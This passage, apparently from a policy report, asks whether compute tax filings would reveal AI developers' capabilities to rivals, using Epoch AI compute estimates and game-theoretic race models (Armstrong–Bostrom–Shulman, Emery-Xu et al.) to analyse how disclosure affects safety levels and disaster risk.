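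These dollar figures are hard to convert into chip counts because the price Anthropic pays is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At the August 2025 rental prices that Epoch AI cites, $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, that would pay for 2.9 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic may now pay much more. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), citing SpaceX's share-offering documents, reports that Anthropic rents more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which could be as much as $7.80 per chip-hour. Even if all those chips were GB200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the price would be around $3 per H100-equivalent hour, and $40 billion a year would pay for only 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

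Some rivals know more than the public does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but also rent compute to it, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors these suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute needs. Competitors without such contracts make estimates. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim, describes a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on this number but cautions that OpenAI may have been biased.

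Model releases are far better evidence of a developer's progress than compute figures. Once a developer releases a model, competitors can test it themselves, and a compute figure would add little to the results. The remaining uncertainty is about models still in training or in private use.

### Which fields would be new

Epoch AI's model can be used to make a rough estimate of how much an exact power figure would narrow the range for Anthropic's computing capacity. The model multiplies Anthropic's total power by the computing speed that each megawatt supports, and both numbers are uncertain. If a filing confirmed the central power estimate of 1,377 megawatts, only the uncertainty about computing speed per megawatt would remain. The range would shrink from 0.84–1.72 million H100-equivalents to about 1.03–1.40 million, so the top would be 1.4 times the bottom instead of twice. This modest improvement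 would require a company-wide figure, which returns for separate sites would not provide.

By the same calculation, rivals would learn much less about Google DeepMind from a filing. Epoch AI is unsure mainly about how Google divides its machines between DeepMind, outside customers and its own products, and puts DeepMind's share between 32 and 67 percent. A rival who knew that Google had exactly 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation, Epoch AI's central estimate, could narrow DeepMind's portion only to between 1.1 and 2.3 million, compared with 1.0 to 2.5 million without the filing. Disclosure by site would therefore reveal more about developers that occupy whole campuses than about those inside a large parent company.

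For the largest data centers, reporting a site's peak power would add little to what rivals know. It would add more for the many sites below 100 megawatts that Epoch AI says it may miss, since the Warner bill applies from 25 megawatts. Rivals are less likely to know a site's monthly energy use, because cooling equipment indicates its capacity but not how much of that capacity it uses. For example, a site with a peak of 120 megawatts that used 43,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month ran at half its peak power on average. However, the U.S. Senate text asks for electricity "contracted for or consumed", and an operator that reported only the contracted amount would not reveal its actual use.

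Rivals most lack the tenant's name and share. The electricity texts do not require this information, and the Wyden proposal would probably require it only for some of the largest customers. None of the electricity rules include the type of chip either, which accounts for much of the remaining error. If the Casar tax covered in-house tokens, a return that included the work of unreleased models would be more direct evidence of progress than any figure in megawatts, even though tokens convert poorly to FLOP.

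Companies would also find it harder to exaggerate in tax filings than in what they tell investors. A developer seeking funds has reason to make its own fleet look large and its competitor's small, but a taxpayer would prefer to report a low figure and faces penalties for a false one. Rivals could therefore use a return to check a developer's claims about its fleet, even if they already knew the figure roughly.

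### How delay erodes the figure

An old filing understates how much compute a growing developer has now. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the reported figure is t years old, the current amount is g^t times that figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates faster growth for the leading developers, with compute spending rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The table shows how many times larger the current amount would be than the reported one.

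| Age of the figure | 2.5-fold growth a year | 3-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 23 months | 5.8 | 8.2 | 14.3 |

Four months is about the time between the end of June and Anthropic's October filing. On the day a Warner bill report is due, the ages of its monthly figures range roughly between those in the last two rows. Investors in a listed company usually get a new figure every quarter, so a listed developer's tax filing would often be more out of date than the figures its investors already have.

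Rivals can adjust an old figure for growth because they know roughly how fast the industry is expanding, but uncertainty about the rate makes the result less precise. If a rival believes a developer's compute grows between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year, an exact figure from a year ago gives a current estimate whose upper end is 1.6 times its lower end. That uncertainty roughly cancels what an exact power figure would add to a current estimate of Anthropic's compute. If the figure is two months old, the upper end is only 8 percent above the lower end. Epoch AI published its own estimates for the end of 2025 in September 2026, so a prompt filing could improve on them just by being more recent.

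Growth is also uneven. Anthropic's compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A rival that assumed they would grow fourfold a year would have expected $7.9 billion in the third quarter, about a fifth less than the nearly $10 billion Anthropic actually spent.

In a race, a developer cares mostly about its size relative to its rivals, and delay makes figures less misleading about relative size than about absolute size. If two companies grow at the same rate and report at the same time, the ratio between them stays correct however old the figures are, but it becomes outdated if their growth rates differ. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic had about 68 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If each company's compute kept growing as fast as its spending, Anthropic would reach 91 percent after one year and overtake OpenAI during the second. At that point,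 figures that were 23 months old would still show OpenAI ahead.

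## Theory: a race that the most capable developer always wins

Tax filings can affect safety only if developers behave differently once they know how capable their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of such a response. It calculates the risk of disaster when no developer knows anyone's capability, when each knows only its own, and when all know everyone's. The paper does not deal with taxes or compute.

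### The model

In the model, n developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never finish. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A developer values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

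Moving from no safety to complete safety lowers a developer's score by one point, so μ measures how much differences in capability matter compared with that loss. If μ is 5, a developer with a capability of 4 can take every precaution and still beat a rival with a capability of 2 that takes none. If μ is 0.5, no lead in capability is large enough to make up for the lost point.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real developers might reach this equilibrium gradually, as each cuts safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

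### How much safety developers choose

With no information, all developers are in the same situation, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one developer cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the developer gains es from each extra win. But its AI is also riskier by ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain, εes/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en).

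Under private information, a developer can adjust its safety to its own capability, x. Suppose there are two developers and both choose s = kx, giving scores of (1 − k)x. Cutting safety by ε lets a developer overtake a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher, which raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ). Each extra win is again worth es, or ekx. The developer would have won anyway with probability x/μ, so the cut also lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e). With n developers, s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak developers take the most risk because they rarely win, and so rarely suffer from their own lack of precautions.

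Under public information, the leader's safety depends on the next developer's incentive to overtake it. Suppose the gap is 0.2, e is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the rival would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff below 0.2. If it loses, it gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, it would lose the race. In general, the leader's safety is gap/e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the laggard's safety as (1 − e) × gap/e, which makes the two scores equal.

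The table gives the results for n developers. Safety cannot exceed 1, so where a formula in the second column gives more than 1, the winner is completely safe.

| Information | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
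| Public | gap/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

### Two cases with opposite results

In a race between two developers with e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1 when they have no information, and there is no risk. Under private information, the winner's safety is half its capability. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. Under public information, the risk rises to 5/12.

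Now suppose e and μ are both 0.5. With no information, both developers choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 1/2. Under private information, the winner's safety is its capability divided by 1.5. The higher of the two capabilities averages 1/3, so average safety is 2/9 and the risk is 7/9. Under public information, the winner's safety is twice the gap between the two capabilities. The gap averages 1/6, so average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. This race is therefore safer under public information than under private information, but safest with no information.

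The order changes because publicity has a drawback that matters most when μ is high and an advantage that grows as enmity falls. The drawback arises because safety cannot exceed 1. With two developers and e = 1, the winner's safety under private information is x/2, which is the gap that a developer with capability x can expect if it is ahead. Under publicity, the winner's safety depends on the actual gap instead. Without the ceiling, small and large gaps would cancel out and the average risk would be the same. But a gap of 1.8 brings no more safety than a gap of 1, so it cannot offset a gap of 0.2, which cuts safety to 0.2. When μ is 2, the gap exceeds 1 in a quarter of races, and the ceiling accounts for the whole increase in average risk from 1/3 under private information to 5/12 under publicity.

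Publicity has an advantage because safety responds more strongly to enmity when information is public. Under public information, halving enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety at any given gap, up to the ceiling. Under private information, it raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. The increase is smaller because developers' scores move closer together as they become more careful, so a small cut in safety overtakes more potential rivals and is more tempting. In the second case, the gap is never large enough for safety to reach the ceiling, so publicity has the advantage without the drawback.

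The formulas imply that publicity is safer than private information for any number of developers if e is below 1 and μ is below e. As μ rises, private information eventually becomes safer. With two developers, this happens at a μ of about 2.2 if e is 0.25, 1.7 if e is 0.5, and 1.4 if e is 0.9. If e is 1, the two conditions are equally risky up to a μ of 1, and publicity is riskier above that. For e up to about 0.62, the reversal happens at μ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)², which does not match the formulas in the table.

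Further cases show how much the size of the effect varies:

| Developers | e | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

Public information more than triples the risk for two developers when μ is 5, but hardly matters for five developers when μ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues explain why it does so much harm when μ is high. Under private information, a reckless winner must have low capability, so every other developer must too, and the probability of that falls as 1/μ^n. Under public information, a reckless winner needs only one close rival, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ.

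### Is the information itself a hazard?

The body of the paper says that publicity can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are low, so the model does not support a general rule that disclosure makes races more dangerous. The abstract, however, says that the more developers know about each other's capabilities, "the more the danger increases". Readers often take this as the main result, although the second case also contradicts it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the finding accurately. It says that ignorance is safest and that private information is safer than public in many cases, but not when enmity is low enough.

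Armstrong and colleagues call the result an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Two of the paper's subtypes fit tax filings, although it does not discuss such filings. A competitiveness hazard arises when a rival learns something that strengthens it at one's own expense, and a developer would probably fear this from a published return. An unveiling hazard arises when a market or policy works only because of shared ignorance. For example, insurance becomes impossible once everyone knows who will fall ill. The race resembles this second subtype because shared knowledge of who is ahead harms everyone, including the leader.

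Bostrom's later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, makes a more cautious claim about capability than the 2013 abstract. It argues that openness about source code, science and "possibly" capability could tighten a race, while openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly beneficial. Reporting how much compute a developer uses for safety would partly count as openness about safety measures, but none of the 2026 tax texts calls for that figure.

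### What disclosure does at a given gap

The probabilities above are averages over all the capabilities developers might have, but a filing would reveal one particular gap in capability. The condition below follows from the formulas for private and public information, though Armstrong and colleagues do not state it.

If the leader's capability x is below en − e + 1, disclosure lowers its safety when:

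gap/e < x/(en − e + 1)

If x is higher, the leader is completely safe under private information, and disclosure lowers its safety whenever the gap is smaller than e.

For two developers with e = 1 and x below 2, the condition means that the rival has more than half the leader's capability. If the leader's capability is 1.2, its safety under private information is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If a disclosure then shows that the rival's capability is 0.9, the gap is 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. If it shows 0.3 instead, the gap is 0.9 and the risk falls to 10 percent.

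The next table shows how strong the second-placed developer must be, as a share of the leader's capability, before disclosure lowers the leader's safety. It assumes that x is below en − e + 1.

| Developers | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 88% |

The threshold is higher with five developers because the leader already expects a rival to be close behind. Only a very close rival is worse news than the leader expected.

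These percentages depend on where the scale starts. Adding the same amount to everyone's capability leaves the race unchanged, so zero in the model is the weakest capability a developer could have. Half the leader's capability therefore means halfway between that minimum and the leader. An ordinary benchmark score has no such zero point, so a rival that scores half as well as the leader is not necessarily at the threshold. For two developers with e = 1, the condition can be stated without a scale: disclosure lowers the leader's safety if the gap is smaller than the leader would have expected knowing it was ahead.

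### Applying the model to filings

The model is safest when developers do not know even their own capability. Tax secrecy could not produce this condition, since a developer knows its own compute and can test its own models. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the condition as a lower bound on what real competitors know. For filings, the relevant comparison in the first worked case is therefore between a risk of 1/3 under private information and 5/12 under public information, not the zero risk under complete ignorance.

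Even that comparison probably exaggerates the effect of filings, because in the model's private-information case a developer knows only that its rival's capability is somewhere between 0 and μ. If real developers' estimates already imply roughly the right gap, leaders have adjusted their safety to it, and an exact figure would change little. Filings would matter most when they contradicted what rivals believed.

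Jensen and colleagues assume that compute has diminishing returns, so compute figures make a rival look further behind in capability than it is, unless readers correct for this. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google DeepMind had 91 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. With β at one half and equally efficient use of compute, that would correspond to about 95 percent of OpenAI's performance, which is above every threshold in the table. If the model applied and OpenAI had known nothing about Google DeepMind's position, learning it would have made OpenAI less careful. But the two companies do not necessarily use compute equally well, and OpenAI certainly knew something about Google DeepMind's position.

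Filings could also make a leader overconfident. If it judged a rival such as Z.ai by compute alone, it would overestimate its lead. It might then take more precautions than would be optimal in the model for its actual lead, and the rival might win.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The model treats capability as fixed, so it cannot include the price effect of a compute tax. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In that race, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on the size of the market. A tax that reduced firms' resources could therefore also raise or lower that risk, apart from any effect of what its filings disclosed.

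Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety always reduces performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quotes doubts about this from Miles Brundage, who points out that customers may reward careful companies and that AI designed to work closely with people might need safety to be useful. In the model, a smaller performance loss from safety is equivalent to a higher μ. If two developers have e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1 percent under private information and 10 percent under public information. A smaller loss therefore makes the race safer overall, but it also makes public information riskier relative to private information.

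Equal enmity is a less realistic assumption, since a company may dread losing to one competitor but not mind losing to another. The argument for gap/e uses only the second-placed developer's enmity, because that developer decides whether to overtake. If enmities differ, e should be the second-placed developer's. At a gap of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe if that developer's enmity is 0.3, but the leader's safety is only 0.3 if that enmity is 1, however friendly the leader is. Enmity would not appear on a tax return, so a leader that saw a close rival in the filings would have to guess how much that rival would mind losing.

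Governments or developers could also reduce enmity directly. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits. This shrinks the prize for winning, and losers benefit if they value the causes that receive the donations. Suppose e is 1, the winner gives away half its profits, and developers regard the donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a leader with a gap of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. A compute tax would do little to narrow the difference between winning and losing, because winners and losers both pay it as they use compute.

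Developers in the model choose their safety only once, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes it as a static model. That paper finds that when firms can keep adjusting their speed, hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together. In a single round, a leader that learns of a close rival can only cut its own safety, because it cannot offer to slow down if the rival does too.

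The assumption of a certain winner matters most when two developers are close. Under public information, their scores are level in equilibrium, so the smallest further cut in safety would turn the laggard's certain defeat into certain victory. A leader whose rival is just behind can therefore take almost no precautions without losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that this requires perfect knowledge of how research effort turns into results. If luck also played a part, a small cut would only slightly improve a developer's chance of winning, and close rivals would have less reason to abandon safety.

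## Theory: a race in which luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the race described above, but limit it to two rivals and let luck help decide the winner. The rivals are states racing for a military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon, but the mathematics applies equally to companies.

A higher score (capability minus safety) now improves a developer's chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

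chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time if m is 5, 88 percent if m is 10, and practically always if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Taking every precaution lowers a developer's score by one point. If two developers are equally capable, and one takes every precaution while the other takes none, the reckless one wins 88 percent of the time when m is 2 and 99.8 percent when m is 6.

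Decisiveness should be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an old one. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), argues that the current gap between leader and laggard will matter more if powerful AI comes from running known algorithms on more chips than if it needs a new algorithm. The draft does not discuss filings, but its argument implies that compute figures would be most informative in the most decisive races.

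### Close and distant rivals

The effect of luck is easiest to see when two developers know that they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity and s is the safety level that both have chosen. The developer would have won half the time anyway, so the added danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/(em). With e = 1 and m = 5, both developers choose a safety level of 0.4, whereas without luck they would choose zero.

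The table extends this calculation to unequal rivals under public information, with e = 1. It shows the probability of disaster.

| Gap in capability | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 55% | 71% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 24% | 27% | 10% |

In this model, publicity makes developers compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety when they learn they are close. Luck weakens both effects, so close rivals keep more of their precautions, but a wide gap offers less protection than it would without luck. At a gap of 0.9 and m = 5, the laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.26 and still wins 22 percent of the time. Without luck it would never win, so its low safety level would do no harm.

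### The five propositions

Emery-Xu and colleagues state their main results as five propositions. In the formulas, F(c) is the probability that a rival's capability plus the luck of the race is below c.

| Proposition | Result | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With no information, both choose safety μ/(2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is lower | Closed form |
| 2 | Under private information, a developer of capability x chooses the integral of F(c)^e up to x, divided by F(x)^e, or 1 if that is lower | Explicit formula, but the risk needs numerical integration |
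| 3 | Under public information, there is exactly one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes | Existence result; closed form only without luck, otherwise numerical |
| 4 | Risk rises with m under no information and private information; under public information it is higher without luck than when luck decides everything | Proof at the extremes for public information, simulation in between |
| 5 | No information is at least as safe as private information; the ranking of private and public depends on m | Proof for the first half, numerical example for the second |

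The last result is the one that matters for disclosure. The article illustrates it with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. In its figure, public information is safer than private information below m = 6 and riskier above. Emery and colleagues give the values behind the comparison. At m = 4, the winner's average safety is 0.639 under private information and 0.689 under public information. At m = 7, it is 0.555 and 0.530. (The draft prints e = 0.2 beside these numbers, but the formulas reproduce them only with e = 0.9.)

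The article attributes the reversal to how quickly developers respond to luck. Under public information, close rivals have almost equal scores, so a fall in m sharply reduces what either gains from cutting safety. Under private information, developers don't know whether their rival is close, and they raise safety more slowly as m falls.

### A problem with the private-information formula

Proposition 2 fails a simple test. When μ is almost zero, all developers have nearly the same capability and know it, so private and public information should lead to the same behavior. In this case, Proposition 1 and the public-information equilibrium both give a safety level of 2/(em). With e = 1, that is 2/m, but Proposition 2 gives about 1.39/m.

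The proof's mistake is to add luck to the rival's capability and then have the rival choose its safety as if the total were its capability. This would require the rival to know its luck in advance. It also makes the chance of winning depend on the gap in capability, when in the model it depends on the gap in score.

The ranking changes when the private-information race is solved numerically from the model's own payoffs and winning probabilities. The table shows the probability of disaster for the article's example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. The recalculated figures are approximate.

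| Decisiveness | No information | Private, by Proposition 2 | Private, recalculated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 37% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Private information is now safer at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the reversal at m = 6 disappears. Luck can also remove publicity's advantage. In the earlier case with e and μ both at 0.5, publicity reduced the risk from 78 to 67 percent when the best performer always won. With m = 10, the risk is about 50 percent whether information is public or private.

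These examples undercut the article's best-known conclusion, that public information is safer except in highly decisive races, but a handful of parameter values cannot settle the general question. Two other findings hold in these examples: risk falls when luck matters more, and developers are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves.

### The condition without luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues' condition for publicity to be riskier without luck contains a cube that should be a square. The published article, the August 2023 manuscript and the 2022 draft all print the condition as μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e).

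The correct condition follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two developers. If μ is at least 1 + e, the two risks simplify to:

private risk = (1 + e)²/(3μ²)

public risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

Public risk is higher when 3eμ − e² is greater than (1 + e)², which means:

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

With e = 0.5, the correct threshold is 1.67 and the printed one is 2.42. For e above about 0.62, the correct threshold is below 1 + e, so public information is riskier throughout the range where these formulas apply. With e = 0.9 and μ = 2, for example, the risk is 30 percent under private information and 38 percent under public information. The printed threshold for that case is 2.84, which would wrongly imply that public information is safer.

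If μ is below 1 + e, the private risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) and neither version of the condition applies. The article's example falls in this range. Without luck, its two risks differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the last row of the table above shows a tie.

### Historical cases

The article offers four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information.

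The missile gap is an example of a large gap under private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and quickly built intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the race.

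The dates don't fit that argument well. The American arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after the United States had learned it was far ahead, whereas in the model a leader that discovers a wide gap should relax. The account of the Soviet side also changed from the August 2023 manuscript, in which Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and therefore proceeded more slowly, to the published article, in which they exaggerated their strength to discourage the United States from competing.

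The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 is an example of a race in which the rivals are close and can see each other's progress. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but he sped it up in response, and the first American satellite followed four months later. This is good evidence that a visible rival can make a competitor hurry, but weaker evidence about safety, because the article does not show which precautions the United States dropped.

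South Africa's nuclear program is the article's example of a small gap under private information. The country secretly assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. But the rivals the article names are the two superpowers, which were far ahead and had little reason to race South Africa, whatever they knew about its program.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the example of the fourth case, a large gap under public information. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have not raced to do so. Under the model, this is because they are known to be far behind the nuclear powers. The article also mentions the technology that members receive and the retaliation that a weapons program would risk, and either could explain the restraint without the model.

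The article's example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they spent heavily to speed it up. They later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. These events match the prediction that greater certainty brings greater risk-taking, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime.

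These cases make the model's mechanisms plausible but cannot test the model, because the article uses one selected example for each combination and mostly measures how fast states built things, while the model predicts how careful they were.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A developer that loses the race may still release a dangerous system. To allow for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's safety count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the remaining 1 − γ. With no information, the safety that each developer chooses is multiplied by:

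γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

If e is 0.9 and both developers count equally, the multiplier is 0.55. In the article's example without luck, safety then falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent. A developer still bears the full loss of performance from its precautions, but part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins. Each therefore relies on the other to be careful, much as countries rely on one another to cut carbon emissions.

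A second force lowers risk, because weak developers take more care when their precautions matter even if they lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager report in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum that the first force is stronger, so risk rises overall. For public information, they rely on simulations at m = 5 and m = 10. Their formula for private information reduces to Proposition 2 when only the winner's precautions matter, so its exact values are doubtful.

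If developers that lose the race can cause disasters, the safety of small developers matters too, and filing rules aimed at the largest companies would miss them. The summary nevertheless advises policymakers to focus more on the most capable developers, because these developers have more reason to leave safety to others.

### How decisive and how close is the AI race?

Nobody appears to have estimated m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading AI companies invested significantly in safety even though they published results on their capabilities, which we would not expect in a race without luck. This only weakly supports their model, since companies may invest in safety because customers want it, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that they spend far more on capability than on safety.

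The parameter m describes how surely a lead in performance wins the race. The examples of GPT-5 in 2025 and Z.ai in 2026 are weak evidence about m, because they show only that a lead in compute does not reliably produce a lead in performance. No lead so far has ended the competition, which is better evidence that m is low. Several developers still sell rival models, and buyers can switch between them.

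Future leads could matter more. Emery and colleagues suggest that a race becomes highly decisive if AI suddenly acquires transformative abilities at a certain scale. Being first to market may also be valuable in itself. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

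In the model, equally capable developers choose complete safety if e is 1 and m is 2 or less. No real developer comes close to that. Either the real race is more decisive than this, or the model is wrong to assume that developers can achieve complete safety for a fixed sacrifice. The second explanation is at least as likely, since nobody knows how to reduce the risk from a very powerful AI to zero.

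The gap between the leading American developers looks small. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had 91 percent of OpenAI's compute and Anthropic had 68 percent. If performance grows with the square root of compute and all three use it equally well, both would reach more than 80 percent of OpenAI's performance. Both assumptions are rough, and these percentages can't be converted into the model's units. They still suggest that accurate filings would reveal a close rival more often than a distant one, and publicity reduces safety when the rival is close.

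### Filings as a noisy signal

A tax filing would give developers a better but still imperfect estimate of their rivals' capability, leaving them somewhere between private and public information. Luck in the race is a separate source of uncertainty, since even in the public-information case, where developers know each other's capabilities exactly, they don't know who will win.

No published paper appears to solve this race with a noisy signal of capability. Armstrong and colleagues mention "uncertain and fuzzy" information as a possible refinement but do not pursue it. Emery and colleagues leave partial disclosure to future work. They cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives a noisy signal about a rival's weapons program, but the outcome in that model is preventive war, not the level of safety.

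Economists have studied how partial disclosure affects effort in contests for a prize. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) extends work by Zhang and Zhou in which an organizer designs a signal about how much one contestant values winning. It finds that full disclosure maximizes total effort under some conditions and partial disclosure under others. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, find that disclosure always reduces total investment when individuals compete, but may raise or lower it when groups do. Less effort in a race might mean more safety, but neither paper models a disaster that contestants could cause by hurrying.

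The closest result on AI is in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped developing. The delay makes it harder for both firms to stop. The signal in this model is the rival's decision to stop, not its capability.

The luck model can at least be used to estimate how much more exact information would change the risk when rivals already have good estimates of each other. Suppose two developers look equally capable from outside, e is 1, m is 5, and the remaining uncertainty about each covers a range of 0.3. The risk of disaster is then about 59 percent, and learning each other's exact capability changes it by less than one percentage point. A filing that removed only part of the uncertainty would probably change it even less, unless it showed that the existing estimates were badly wrong.

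## Theory: races over time, in which rivals drop out, catch up or bargain

In a one-shot model, developers choose their precautions once and cannot react to what they learn later. Tax filings would arrive every quarter or year, and after each one a developer could speed up, give up, gamble on a risky system or offer its rivals a deal. Economists have studied such responses since the 1980s, mostly in races for patents. Most of their models represent effort rather than safety, so applying them to AI safety is an inference.

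### Discouraged laggards

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can sometimes decide a patent race. If the leader can always stay ahead, its rival expects to spend money and lose, so the rival drops out and leaves the leader with a monopoly. A laggard keeps racing if it can "leapfrog" the leader by making a discovery. AI developers can probably leapfrog, since OpenAI built GPT-5 with less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. A modest gap in reported compute therefore should not drive out a rival with good ideas.

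Theorists disagree about who works hardest in a race, and when. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, summarizes two earlier models. In Harris and Vickers's model, the leader works harder than the follower and works hardest when the gap is small. In Hörner's, firms invest most when they are far ahead and want to make the lead permanent, or when they are so far behind that the rival may pull away for good. News of a wide gap would therefore reduce effort in Harris and Vickers's model but could increase it in Hörner's.

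Bimpikis and colleagues' own model has two competitors and two stages. A competitor must finish the first stage before it can start the second, and whoever finishes the second wins the prize. When a competitor learns that its rival has already finished the first stage, it stays in the race only if the prize is at least:

(c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ)

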